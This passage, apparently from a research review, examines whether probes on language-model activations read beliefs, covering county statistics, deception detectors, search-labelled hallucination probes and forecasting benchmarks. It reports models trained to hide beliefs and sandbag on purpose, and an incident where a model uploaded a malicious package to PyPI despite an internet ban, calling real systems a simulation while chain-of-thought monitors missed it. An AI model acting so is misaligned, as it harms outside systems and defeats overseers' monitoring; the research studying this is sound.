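The probe's advantage depends on how familiar the statistic is. These are the rank correlations for six of the nine county statistics:

| Statistic | Probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Personal income per person | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| GDP per person | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Mortgages 90 or more days overdue | 0.71 | 0.41 |
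| Business establishments per 100,000 people | 0.68 | 0.03 |

Llama often wrote the exact population, especially for large counties, presumably because that number appears so often online. On the other statistics, its written answers clustered on a few values. The probe rarely hit a figure exactly, but its estimates put the counties in roughly the right order. Data on 1,986 listed US companies showed a similar pattern, with some exceptions such as the ratio of share price to book value, where the written answers scored 0.39 and the probe 0.28. Across counties and companies together, the probe's rank correlation was higher by an average of 0.16 for both Llama 3 8B and the much larger Llama 3 70B.

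This result is stronger than the one for forecasting models, where the probe's main advantage was calibration, which a simple correction to the stated probabilities might have matched. Rank correlation ignores scale, so no such correction could raise the written answers' score of 0.41 on mortgages. The researchers also dropped written answers that were plainly out of range, such as an unemployment rate above 50%, and tested the probe on the remaining counties. If anything, this filtering favours the written answers.

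On most statistics, a probe on Qwen 2.5 32B's activations beat the written answers of both that model and QwQ-32B, a version trained to reason at length. Buckmann and colleagues compared the two models on 500 counties or companies per statistic. QwQ wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, against 8 for Qwen. Its answers were much better than Qwen's on the three county statistics where Qwen did worst, but not consistently better on the others.

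The probe needs few labels. Buckmann and colleagues repeated the test with 25, 50 and 100 training examples. With 50, the probe was more accurate than the written answers on nearly every statistic in all five datasets, which also cover Germany, the UK and the EU. Someone who wanted an estimate for every county could therefore survey 50 and use the probe to estimate the rest, provided the 50 were similar enough to the others.

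### Filling gaps in the data

Two further experiments came closer to that use. In the first, the researchers randomly deleted 10%, 25% or 50% of the values of some statistics and filled the gaps with standard methods, which predict a missing value from the same county's other statistics. They then gave these methods 25 extra numbers per county, summarising the model's activations for a prompt with little more than the county's name. The average error for US counties fell by 14%, so the activations contain information that the other statistics do not.

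The second experiment concerned statistics that an agency publishes only for large areas. The researchers fitted a probe on figures for the 50 states and Washington, D.C., and used it to estimate the figures for counties. For most statistics, the probe beat the model's written answers despite the tiny training set. In the US data, it also beat the naive method of giving every county its state's figure, though in Germany the naive method often did well. For population, however, the Llama probe ranked counties worse than chance. A probe on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, did not have this problem.

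Both experiments needed the true figures to score the estimates. Buckmann and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test the method where county figures don't exist, which is where it would be most useful. Their random deletions have the same limitation, since real gaps in official data are seldom random.

### Counties without a mortgage figure

The gaps in the mortgage statistic are far from random. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US government agency, calculates the figures from a 5% sample of the country's home loans. According to CFPB's *Download the data* (2026), a county appears only if the sample contains at least 1,000 of its mortgages. That corresponds to about 20,000 mortgages in the whole county, so only populous counties are listed. The CFPB's county file is a little under ten times the size of its state file for the same months, which suggests that it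 lists very roughly 500 of the 3,142 counties.

The bureau leaves out the others because a rate from a small number of records is imprecise, as CFPB's *About the data* explains. If 1% of a county's borrowers are seriously behind, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 loans and 1 point for a sample of 100, which is as large as the rate itself.

The probe's 0.71 on mortgages is therefore a result about large counties. The same gap in the data kept Buckmann and colleagues from testing the probe on mortgages within single states. They required at least 50 counties with data, and no state had that many. Even Texas had mortgage figures for fewer than 50 of its 254 counties.

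The probe is probably less accurate on the small counties. The model's training data will have included far more about Los Angeles County than about a county with a few thousand residents, and its written population figures were most often exact for large counties. But nobody can measure the difference directly. Statistical corrections for missing outcomes usually give more weight to the checked cases that resemble the unchecked ones, but here the checked cases include no small counties.

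Unemployment figures could provide indirect evidence, because they exist for nearly every county. Researchers could fit an unemployment probe only on the counties that have mortgage figures, then test it on held-out large counties and on small ones. If accuracy were much lower on the small counties, that would be a reason to doubt the mortgage estimates. A small drop would be mildly reassuring, though the model's training data might not cover mortgage arrears as much as unemployment, or might cover them more.

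Data can also be missing for reasons related to the rate being estimated. After a disaster, the companies that collect mortgage payments may record a loan as up to date despite a missed payment, or stop reporting the loan. The CFPB warns that overdue loans are more likely than others to have missing data then, which lowers the published rate. Suppose 30 of a county's 1,000 sampled loans, or 3%, are seriously overdue. If 20 of the overdue loans and 10 of the others drop out of the records after a flood, the published rate is 10 out of 970, or about 1%. A probe that gave the correct 3% would be marked wrong. The CFPB also revises old figures as credit records change, so the same estimate can score differently against different versions of the data.

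### Reading an estimate or working one out

Even a perfect score on every county would leave open where the estimates come from. Suppose a model's activations represent how rich each county is and which region it's in, but nothing about mortgages. People in poorer counties tend to fall behind on their mortgages more often. A probe fitted on true mortgage figures would learn to estimate arrears from income and region, and it would rank new counties well even though the model had never combined those facts itself. An economist can similarly predict arrears from a table of incomes without the table having a belief about mortgages.

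The way the researchers fit the probe makes this more than a remote possibility. Let m(h) be the model's own estimate, if it has one, computed from its activations h. The training labels are the true figures y, and the function of h with the smallest average squared error is E[y | h], the average true figure among counties with those activations. By definition,

E[(y − E[y | h])²] ≤ E[(y − m(h))²].

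With enough data and a flexible enough form, a probe will therefore be at least as accurate as any estimate the model makes, whether or not it reads that estimate. If the model overestimates arrears by one point throughout the South, and the activations also encode which counties are southern, the fitted probe will subtract the point. Its output is then more accurate than the model's belief. Real probes are linear and trained on limited data, so they only approximate this, but training pushes them towards the truth even where the model is mistaken.

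Several of Buckmann and colleagues' experiments help show how much of this happened. They fitted probes on prompts that contained only a name, such as "Orange County, California", without asking for any statistic. If the probe reads an estimate that the model forms in response to the question, removing the question should make the probe less accurate. It did for the four regional datasets, but for companies it made no difference on most statistics, which suggests that the company probe was using general knowledge about the firm. The regional result could also have another explanation, because a question about mortgages may make economic facts about a county more prominent in the hidden states without the model ever estimating a rate.

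Fifty labelled examples are not many for learning a complicated relationship among 4,096 numbers, but they are enough for a simple one, so the probe's success could mean that the model has an estimate ready. The researchers also reduced the activations to the five directions in which they vary most across counties, chosen without looking at the mortgage figures. A probe on those five numbers scored 0.65, not far below the full probe's 0.71. One of the five might be the model's estimate of the mortgage arrears rate, but they might equally describe a county's general character, such as how prosperous or rural it is, which would predict arrears fairly well on its own.

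A test on unfamiliar statistics was evidence against a ready-made estimate. If a model stored "high" or "low" in the same form for every statistic a prompt mentioned, a decoder trained on eight county statistics should be able to read the ninth. Buckmann and colleagues tried this with a small neural network, which usually did worse than the model's written answers. Training on unemployment in Europe and the UK and testing on unemployment in the US, for example, didn't work reliably either. The model could still store each statistic in its own form, but a decoder would then need labelled examples of that statistic to read it, which brings back the original problem.

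The best evidence that a probe can read information the model itself holds comes from a variant of this experiment. The researchers added the statistic they wanted to estimate to the training data, labeled with the model's written answers instead of the true figures. They kept the true figures for the other statistics. The resulting estimates beat the written answers almost every time, by an average of 7.2 percentage points of rank correlation. The mortgage estimates, for example, used no true mortgage figures, so the probe could not have learned from such figures how income translates into arrears.

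A likely explanation is that each written answer is a noisy version of a better internal estimate. If the model writes 2% for some counties and 3% for others that it represents almost identically, a decoder trained on thousands of such answers will predict a value in between, averaging out the noise. Those estimates are more plausibly the model's own than the higher-scoring ones, although the true figures for the other statistics may also have helped.

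### An inflation probe that responded to hawks

A probe can also respond to wording unrelated to the quantity it predicts. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Position*, a paper that criticises exaggerated claims about AI. They used FOMC-RoBERTa, a small language model that other researchers had trained to sort statements from the US central bank into "hawkish" (favouring high interest rates), "dovish" and neutral. Altmeyer and colleagues ran the bank's statements through the model and fitted ridge regressions from its activations to inflation. On later data, the probes predicted inflation about as well as a simple forecast from past inflation.

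They then wrote sentences about rising and falling prices, and matching sentences about birds. "Consumer prices are at all-time highs" became "The number of hawks is at all-time highs". The probe predicted higher inflation for sentences about growing numbers of hawks and lower inflation for sentences about shrinking numbers of doves, though the effect was somewhat weaker than for prices. If the probe had captured an understanding of consumer prices, the sentences about birds should not have affected its predictions.

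The size of that effect is hard to interpret, partly because there were only ten sentences of each kind. Altmeyer and colleagues wrote five themselves, then had ChatGPT draft many more, sorted the drafts by the probe's prediction, and picked the other five by hand. Seeing the predictions while choosing could easily have exaggerated the result. "Hawk" and "dove" are also unfortunate choices for a model trained to recognise hawkish and dovish statements. Still, the example shows that a probe may respond to phrases such as "back to target" in any context.

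Buckmann and colleagues tested their probes only on the kinds of prompt used in training. A comparable check would be to ask the model for the share of library books in each county that are 90 or more days overdue, and apply the mortgage probe to the activations. If the probe still ranked counties by their mortgage arrears, its output would depend on the county named in the prompt regardless of the statistic requested.

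Altmeyer and colleagues also fitted a probe to an untrained neural network and recovered a rough world map from it. They had fed the network noisy coordinates of each place, so the location was already in the input. This is less worrying for the county results, because a prompt with a county's name doesn't contain its mortgage rate, and whatever the probe uses must come largely from what Llama learned in training. The experiment does show that finding a quantity in activations is weak evidence that the model uses it.

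### Knowing the fact does not settle the belief

The published figure doesn't show what a model believed either. If Llama writes that 1% of a county's mortgages are overdue, but the probe and the published figure both give 3%, the model may believe 3%, believe 1% or have no belief about the rate.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses this problem for detectors meant to catch a model lying. Testing such a detector requires examples of lies, and a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. A model may get a recent event wrong because its training data ended earlier, and a lie detector should not flag that error.

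Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini's claim to be Qwen was clearly false, so anyone labelling statements by the facts would have called it a lie. But Gemini kept to the claim under ordinary questioning, and usually gave it up only when the researchers presented strong evidence or used prompts close to a jailbreak. With more theatrical prompts, such as one casting the model as a secret service agent, asking it to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed what the model believed about itself. They considered whether Gemini was merely obeying its instructions, but telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

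They define a system as having a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. The mortgage probe's estimates don't yet qualify as beliefs by this standard. The most obvious behaviour to predict is the model's answer when someone asks for the rate, and the estimates often disagree with that answer. The estimates might predict other behaviour better, such as which of two counties the model names as having more arrears, or how cautious its advice to a lender is for each. Buckmann and colleagues did not test this.

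Some philosophers instead hold that a belief requires an internal structure that represents the claim, however the system uses it. On that view, the probe's estimates might be beliefs even if they never affect an answer, but only if the activations represent the mortgage rate itself and not just the facts from which a probe can calculate it. Smith and colleagues allow that an explicit representation might be enough for belief, though they don't think it's necessary. On either account, the claim that models "know more than they say" needs more support than a higher correlation.

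Researchers sometimes treat a model's occasional correct answers as evidence of knowledge. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, for example, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) take them to show that a model has knowledge it usually contradicts. This inference is reasonable for a distinctive fact that nobody would guess by luck, but weak for a mortgage rate, because a model whose guesses range from 1% to 5% will sometimes be right by chance.

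### Models whose beliefs researchers have verified

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to establish what a model believes separately from what is true. They trained models to hold a particular belief, then looked for signs of it. Before building the 13 models described earlier, they reviewed seven families of models that others had trained to conceal something. They found little evidence that most of these believed what they were supposedly hiding. Many could have learned only to give a certain answer to a certain cue.

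To make one of their own models, the researchers wrote instructions that described a hidden belief, for example that the user is a woman, and explained how to deny it. They collected the model's reasoning and answers under those instructions, had another model tidy them, and trained the original model on the result without the instructions. When they tested lie detectors on the trained models, they kept only responses whose written reasoning clearly showed the belief.

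This reasoning might be a habit copied from the training examples, so the researchers also looked for the belief in unfamiliar tasks. They asked the model to translate into French a passage in which the user had gone to a bakery and was pleased with the trip. The French wording depends on the speaker's gender, and the model that believed the user was a woman chose the feminine forms. Across a range of such tasks, models built on Qwen 3.5 assumed the intended gender 60% of the time, and those built on Qwen 3.6 did so 78% of the time. Models trained to do badly on purpose in mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems, including ones disguised as interview puzzles. An older model that was supposed to believe the user was female still assumed a man 23% of the time.

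These percentages could be below 100 even if the model firmly held the belief, because it could do many of the tasks without using it. They are good evidence that the belief affects more than the answers the model saw in training, but they don't prove that the model held it during any particular denial. Cooney and colleagues describe their evidence as only probabilistic.

The same approach could help settle the argument about county statistics. Researchers could train a model on documents that give false mortgage rates for a few dozen counties, then estimate the rates in those counties from the model's hidden states, using a probe fitted on the other counties. The estimates would match the false rates if the probe read the model's beliefs, but would stay near the true rates if they were based on income and region. The researchers would first have to confirm that the model had accepted the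 false rates, for instance by asking it for lending advice that depended on them. Smith and colleagues point out that training on invented documents doesn't always implant a belief, especially an implausible one, and that checking whether it has is as hard as establishing that a model holds any other belief.

That check is circular in the way described earlier. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that it restricts them to lies their own method can detect, which may be the easier ones. The check also favours detectors that use the same evidence. A language model that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on their models, well above the other detectors, but the researchers had selected responses whose reasoning was revealing. They don't know whether beliefs that one method can confirm are generally easier for other methods to find. If they are, tests on verified beliefs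 will overstate how well a probe reads beliefs that a model never expresses, which may include a county estimate that appears in the activations but not in the answers.

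## Hallucination probes labelled by searching for evidence

Anyone could download the answers for the news events and official statistics in the previous sections. But when a model writes a page about a court case or a medical treatment, nobody publishes the right answers for the dozens of names, dates and citations in it, so someone has to look each one up. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model with web search to check them, then trained probes to predict that model's verdicts. The probes did much better than measures of the writing model's own uncertainty. However, the searching model makes mistakes, and a probe trained on its verdicts can score well by learning to repeat those mistakes.

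### How a search becomes a label

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement, such as a citation of an article that doesn't exist. To collect many of them, the researchers asked five open models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, fact-seeking questions and requested as many names, numbers and dates as possible. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, short stretches of text such as "Justice Scalia" or "43.5 meters". It searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". An entity has to be right in its context, so a real judge credited with someone else's opinion should not be labelled "Supported".

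Entities suit a probe because they have exact positions in the text. Earlier checking systems rewrote an answer as a list of claims, which lost the link between each claim and the tokens it came from. The drawback of using entities is that many errors are about how real things are related. For example, "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" names a real academy, but the election may never have happened. In such cases Claude sometimes marked the whole phrase.

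Obeso and colleagues instructed Claude to be sceptical of very specific or obscure claims, and to choose "Insufficient Information" instead of guessing. They then counted claims with that label as hallucinations. This makes sense for a tool that warns readers about unsupported details, but it means some claims labelled as hallucinations are true.

Obeso and colleagues checked the labels in two main ways. First, a person who couldn't see Claude's labels used web search to check 50 randomly chosen entities, and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. The sample is small, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 71% to 92%, and a person using a search engine may miss the same evidence Claude missed. Second, they had a model reword Wikipedia passages and insert 904 errors. Claude caught 729 of the errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities from unaltered text. They warn that the labels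 may be less accurate on ordinary answers, because facts from Wikipedia are easy to look up.

Claude missed the other 175 planted errors because it never picked them out for checking. It gave the right verdict on every planted error it did check. On long answers, the researchers scored the probes only on entities that Claude had labelled, so an error that Claude overlooked never counted against a probe.

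### The probes and their results

The simplest probe is linear. For each token i it computes pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b) from the activations at a layer 95% of the way through the model. An entity's score is the highest pᵢ among its tokens, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" perhaps only the last digits are wrong. Training minimises

(1 − ω) Σᵢ cᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ ℓ(yₛ, max pᵢ in s),

where ℓ is the penalty used for the forecasting probes, s runs over the entities, and y is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The weight cᵢ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. At the start of training ω is 0 and every token counts. It rises to 1, so that by the end only the highest-scoring token in each entity matters.

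A second version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's weights. It is more accurate, but this training changes the model's activations, so the probe gives less direct evidence of what the original model represents.

The researchers compared the probes with three measures of uncertainty that need no labels. Perplexity is high when the model gave a low probability to the token it wrote, and entropy is high when it spread its probability over many possible tokens. For semantic entropy, the researchers drew ten continuations, grouped them by meaning and computed −Σ p log p over the groups, where p is a group's share of the ten. If all ten give the same year, the result is 0. If five give one year and five another, it is 0.69. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

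| Test | Source of the labels | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | Search | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Medical answers (HealthBench) | Search | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Known answers | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | Known answers | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, however, entropy scored higher than the linear probe on trivia, 0.94 to 0.92. The trivia test was unusually clear-cut, because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right in all five tries or wrong in all five.

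As in the forecasting study, the probes had an advantage because only they learned from labelled examples. *PARALLAX* (2026), a comparison of 22 detection methods, found a similar gap on one benchmark of freely written answers, where two probes trained on labels reached AUROCs of up to 0.91 and every label-free method stayed near chance. Obeso and colleagues have some evidence that labels don't fully explain the gap. When they asked the Llama models whether sentences in the models' own long answers contained a hallucination, the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.68, and training the models on labelled examples of this task barely helped.

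At a threshold that flags 10% of supported entities, even the best probe, the LoRA probe, caught only 72% of the hallucinated ones in LongFact. The researchers also used a probe to stop Llama 3.3 70B from answering short factual questions whenever a token scored above 0.5. Accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 28% to 50%, but the model answered only 19% of the questions instead of 76%, so the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from about 21% to 10%.

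### Claims that leave no public trace

A web search can't confirm every true statement. A model might correctly give the number of nurses at a small clinic in 1987, or repeat what a witness once told a lawyer, without any web page recording it. Researchers can count such claims as false, as Obeso and colleagues did, or leave them out. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, leaves them out by training one of its probes only on examples labelled correct or hallucinated.

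*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Goodfire, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to search for evidence on nearly 5 million entities from answers by a smaller Google model, Gemma 3 12B. Gemini checked each entity twice, and entities that received two different verdicts went into the "insufficient information" group. Overall, 65.5% of entities were supported, 22.9% were not, and 11.6% were in that group. Even if every other verdict is correct, the true share of false entities could be from 22.9% to 34.5%.

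Counting unresolved claims as false can reward a probe for detecting obscurity. Suppose a signal flags exactly the 11.6% of entities without sufficient evidence and carries no information about which of the others are false. Under these labels, it would catch 34% of the "hallucinations" (11.6 of every 34.5) with no false alarms. Its AUROC would be 0.67, close to that of the best uncertainty measure on LongFact, even if every claim it flagged was true. Obeso and colleagues' labels may have different proportions, but their instruction to be cautious about obscure claims makes this problem more likely.

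Leaving the claims out avoids this reward, but the score then covers only documented facts. A probe that is accurate on documented facts but guesses on everything else gets the same score as one that is accurate on both. The difference between these probes matters when the goal is to detect a fraud that a company has kept out of every record.

Many poorly documented claims are never checked by search, and others are left out because of cost. Obeso and colleagues used landmark court cases listed on Wikipedia because models often refused to answer questions about less famous ones. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) labels every sentence of a model's reasoning on trivia questions without web search, because searching for each sentence would be too expensive. Prasad and colleagues used probes as a reward signal to train Gemma to hallucinate less. They estimated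 that 300 training steps, which cost about $3,800 with probes, would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini searching for evidence.

### What an imperfect investigator does to the score

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 250 are false. A probe flags 175 of the false claims and 75 of the true ones, so it is right about 850 claims, or 85%. An investigator with error rates close to those in the Wikipedia audit flags 200 of the false claims and 120 of the true ones, so it is right about 83%. The investigator labels every claim in this example, so a false claim it misses is labelled true rather than left out. The researchers don't know which claims are false, so they count how often the probe and the investigator agree.

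If the probe and the investigator make their mistakes independently, the investigator flags 80% of the false claims and 16% of the true ones, whether or not the probe flagged them. Both are then right about 140 false claims and 567 true ones, and both are wrong about 15 false claims and 12 true ones. They agree on 734 of the 1,000 claims, so the probe's measured accuracy is 73.4%, well below its real accuracy of 85%.

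Now suppose the probe and the investigator share as many mistakes as possible. The 75 false claims that the probe misses include all 50 that the investigator misses, and the 120 true claims that the investigator flags include all 75 that the probe flags. They then agree on 930 claims.

| | Real figure | Measured, independent mistakes | Measured, shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 73% | 93% |
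| False claims flagged | 70% | 48% | 78% |
| True claims flagged | 10% | 14% | 0% |

In general, if the probe is wrong about a share e of all claims, the investigator about a share f, and both about a share c, then

measured accuracy = 1 − e − f + 2c.

The real accuracy is 1 − e, so the measured figure is too high whenever the probe repeats more than half of the investigator's mistakes (c > f/2). If the probe and the investigator make mistakes independently, and the investigator's error rates are known, researchers can calculate the real accuracy from the measured figure. That calculation fails when the two share mistakes, and researchers then need a better investigator to find c.

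Labels based on search are likely to share the model's mistakes, because search engines and training data cover much of the same web. The model may have learned a myth that many websites repeat, and the search may return those websites as evidence for it. The search may also miss a true fact that appears on only one obscure page, and the model may have low confidence in that fact for the same reason.

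Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of distortion in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. Their detectors judged whether an answer was faithful to the passages supplied with it, which requires no web search. One detector, a language model with three worked examples in its prompt, was 73.8% accurate against carefully collected human labels. Its measured accuracy fell to 65.6% when the researchers flipped 15% of those labels at random. It rose to 93.0% when they replaced the labels with the verdicts of a language model that had nearly the same prompt and was itself only about 75% accurate. Against the same verdicts, a different kind of detector, trained on the human labels, fell from 72.7% to 68.5%, so the first detector's higher score depended on how closely it resembled the model that gave the verdicts.

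Training a probe on the investigator's verdicts can produce this resemblance. Obeso and colleagues partly tested for it by having a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, relabel 224 answers. The probes' AUROCs rose by about 0.01 on the new labels, so the probes had not merely learned the quirks of Claude 4 Sonnet. But both models come from the same company and rely on web search, so they may share many mistakes.

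Prasad and colleagues checked everything twice, which removes mistakes that Gemini makes at random but not those it makes every time. Their main result, a 58% drop in hallucinations, also relies on Gemini's verdicts. They acknowledge that using the same prompts and tools for training labels and evaluation makes most labels consistent by construction, so they audited a sample by hand.

### A decoder can predict the investigator

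Labelling by search makes a human simulator less of a concern. This is the decoder in the SmartVault example that reports what a person would conclude from the footage. An invented citation can look genuine to anyone reading the answer, so a decoder that predicted readers' opinions would accept it. The search finds no such article, so training on labels from the search penalises that decoder, though not one that predicts the search results.

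Christiano and colleagues consider three ways of getting better labels and find a counterexample to each. In one of the two that bear on searches for evidence, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the footage. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that there was no tampering. The operator's label is right, and a decoder that simulates the observer gets it wrong. But a decoder that checks for all hundred flaws can do as well in training as a direct translator, which reports what the model represents. The decoder that checks for flaws would still miss tampering that relies on physics no person understands.

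The planted errors in the Wikipedia audit are labels of this kind, since the researchers had the facts changed and so know which ones are false. A detector may do well on such a test by learning what planted errors look like. Chen and colleagues trained a detector that was 99.6% accurate on a benchmark of errors a model had produced on request, but only 72.7% accurate on their own benchmark of naturally occurring errors.

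In the other strategy, AI assistants help people investigate, so they can recognise tampering they would not have understood alone. A language model with web search is a modest version of this. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and competent. Their counterexample is that training a model on data may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than doing science, even with AI help. The vault's predictor could then represent facts that no feasible investigation would uncover. A decoder that simulates the best feasible investigation would match every label but fail to report tampering that the predictor represents and the investigation would miss.

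These arguments concern the worst case and do not show that training is likely to produce such a decoder. Obeso and colleagues' results give some evidence that their probes do more than predict search results. The probes also worked on mathematics problems, where no web page bears on whether a calculation is right. On trivia questions with known answers, probes trained only on search labels came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on trivia.

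Probes trained on one model usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC when applied to text written by another. This result is harder to interpret, because a Llama probe applied to Mistral's answer cannot be detecting what Mistral represents. It may be detecting whether Llama represents the claim as true, or whether Llama represents it as the kind of claim people can confirm.

Testing the probe on the unaltered Wikipedia facts that Claude wrongly flagged would help to separate these explanations. The probe should pass these facts if it tracks the truth and flag them if it predicts Claude's verdicts. The test needs cases where the investigator is known to be wrong, which are easy to construct from an encyclopedia but hard to find among facts that nobody has written down.

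### A model that called the real internet a simulation

Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026 includes internal readings of a belief with much higher stakes. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had to hack a fictional company in a security exercise. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation, but Anthropic's investigation established that they were real.

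The researchers examined the model's activations with a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into a paragraph of description. The model had explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 of its actions. In 44 of these cases (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, although the nearby text contained no doubt that it was simulated. A second tool found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in comparable text. Anthropic considers this only weak evidence of unstated doubts, partly because the autoencoder's descriptions can include made-up details.

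Knowing that the internet was real does little to validate these readings, because all 234 cases concern that same fact. A tool that always produced "this is real" would have been right every time, and AUROC can't be calculated without cases where the answer is no. Running the tool on simulated exercises would show how often it wrongly gives the same description. The tool may also have been describing the evidence in front of Mythos 5 rather than a belief. Separate copies of the model, shown each output from the systems in isolation, judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems.

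The model's behaviour is mixed evidence about whether it believed the internet was real. In reruns, stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to write that the target might be real, but did not significantly change what it did. A line explicitly stating that a host was on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. If the model had already been sure that the internet was real, this line should have made no difference, unless it worked by leaving the model no excuse.

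In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, it said that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. This revision would have changed what a decoder trained on Anthropic's conclusion learned to report, from a sincere mistake to something closer to rationalisation.

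Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage and recklessness, and found that they would have missed what Mythos 5 did in the incident. The monitors shared the model's mistake, accepting its argument that its surroundings were simulated.

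## Forecasting questions that resolve in time to be scored

A future event is a better check than an investigator who shares the model's mistakes, because an election or a bankruptcy settles a question regardless of what anyone believed beforehand. But testers have to wait for the event, and the questions that resolve in the meantime are not a representative sample. Some could only have resolved one way by then, and others were written only because a newspaper later reported the event. Live tests, in which forecasters answer before anyone knows the outcome, remove most of these distortions. However, they have so far mainly scored questions that resolve within weeks or months, and there is little evidence on whether accuracy over that period carries over to forecasts ten or twenty-five years ahead.

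### Questions that could only have resolved one way

Suppose someone had asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so the question could be included in a backtest run in 2025. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that a forecaster who knows the test is taking place in 2025 can answer it without knowing anything about the Queen's health. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could only be known by 2025 if it was "no".

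Among questions that have already resolved, those with distant deadlines are more likely to have resolved "yes". "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can resolve "yes" on any day, but "no" only in 2036. Paleka and colleagues take this example from a dataset by Halawi and colleagues of questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early, so answering them took no forecasting. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for the same reason.

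Shares of this size don't explain a good score on their own. A forecaster that gets all of the early questions right and 70% of the others would score about 71% on the first dataset and 73% on the second. But the distortion grows quickly when the deadlines are long compared with the time the tester has waited.

Suppose there are 1,000 questions of the form "Will X happen within ten years?", and each event has a 3% chance of happening in any year if it hasn't happened already. The chance that a question resolves "yes" is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%.

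| Time since the questions were asked | Questions resolved | Of these, "yes" | Score for always answering "yes" | Score for always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30 | 30 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 years | 141 | 141 | 100% | 0% |
| 9 years | 240 | 240 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 years | 1,000 | 263 | 26% | 74% |

A decoder that always answers "yes" scores 100% for nine years, with more resolved questions counted each year. When the deadline passes, 737 questions resolve "no" at once and its score drops to 26%.

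Asking for probabilities doesn't solve the problem. The first 30 resolved claims are all true, so a decoder that gives every event its true probability of 0.26 has a Brier score of 0.55 on them, much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5. A decoder that gives every event 0.95 scores 0.0025. On the full set, the first decoder does better, scoring 0.19 against 0.67. AUROC can't be calculated after one year because it requires both true and false claims, and every claim resolved by then is true.

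A tester who also counts the 970 open questions can do better. Thirty events among 1,000 questions in a year is a rate of 3%, and if the rate stays constant it compounds to 26% over ten years. Without an assumption about the later years, the tester knows only that the final share of "yes" will be somewhere from 3% to 100%. (A later section covers bounds of this kind.)

A forecaster has to know the date of the test to exploit the question about the Queen, but a probe can exploit the same pattern without that information. If researchers fit a probe on outcomes from an archive with many questions that resolved early, distant deadlines will correlate with "yes" in the training labels, and the fitted weights will reflect that.

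### Questions written from the news

In many recent question sets, including OpenForesight, a language model wrote the questions from news articles after the event. This introduces another bias because journalists mostly write about things that happened. They report a school closure in Nevada but not the schools that stay open in Washington.

Paleka and colleagues examined questions that Dai and colleagues had generated from daily news. One was whether, in early November 2024, somebody would discover a body in a trash can on one particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would have thought to ask this in October, and anyone asked then would sensibly have put the chance near zero, but the answer is "yes". Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the dataset are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they admit that this judgement is subjective.

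To see how much a forecaster could gain from such quirks, the researchers trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the earlier questions and tested it on the later ones. Its input was only the question and the answer options, and it was too old to contain information about the events. On questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%, it got up to 80% right. The researchers then generated new questions by the same method with a better model and better prompts, and DeBERTa still got 55% right. On yes-or-no questions written by people on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, where guessing gives 50%, it got only 55% and 59% right.

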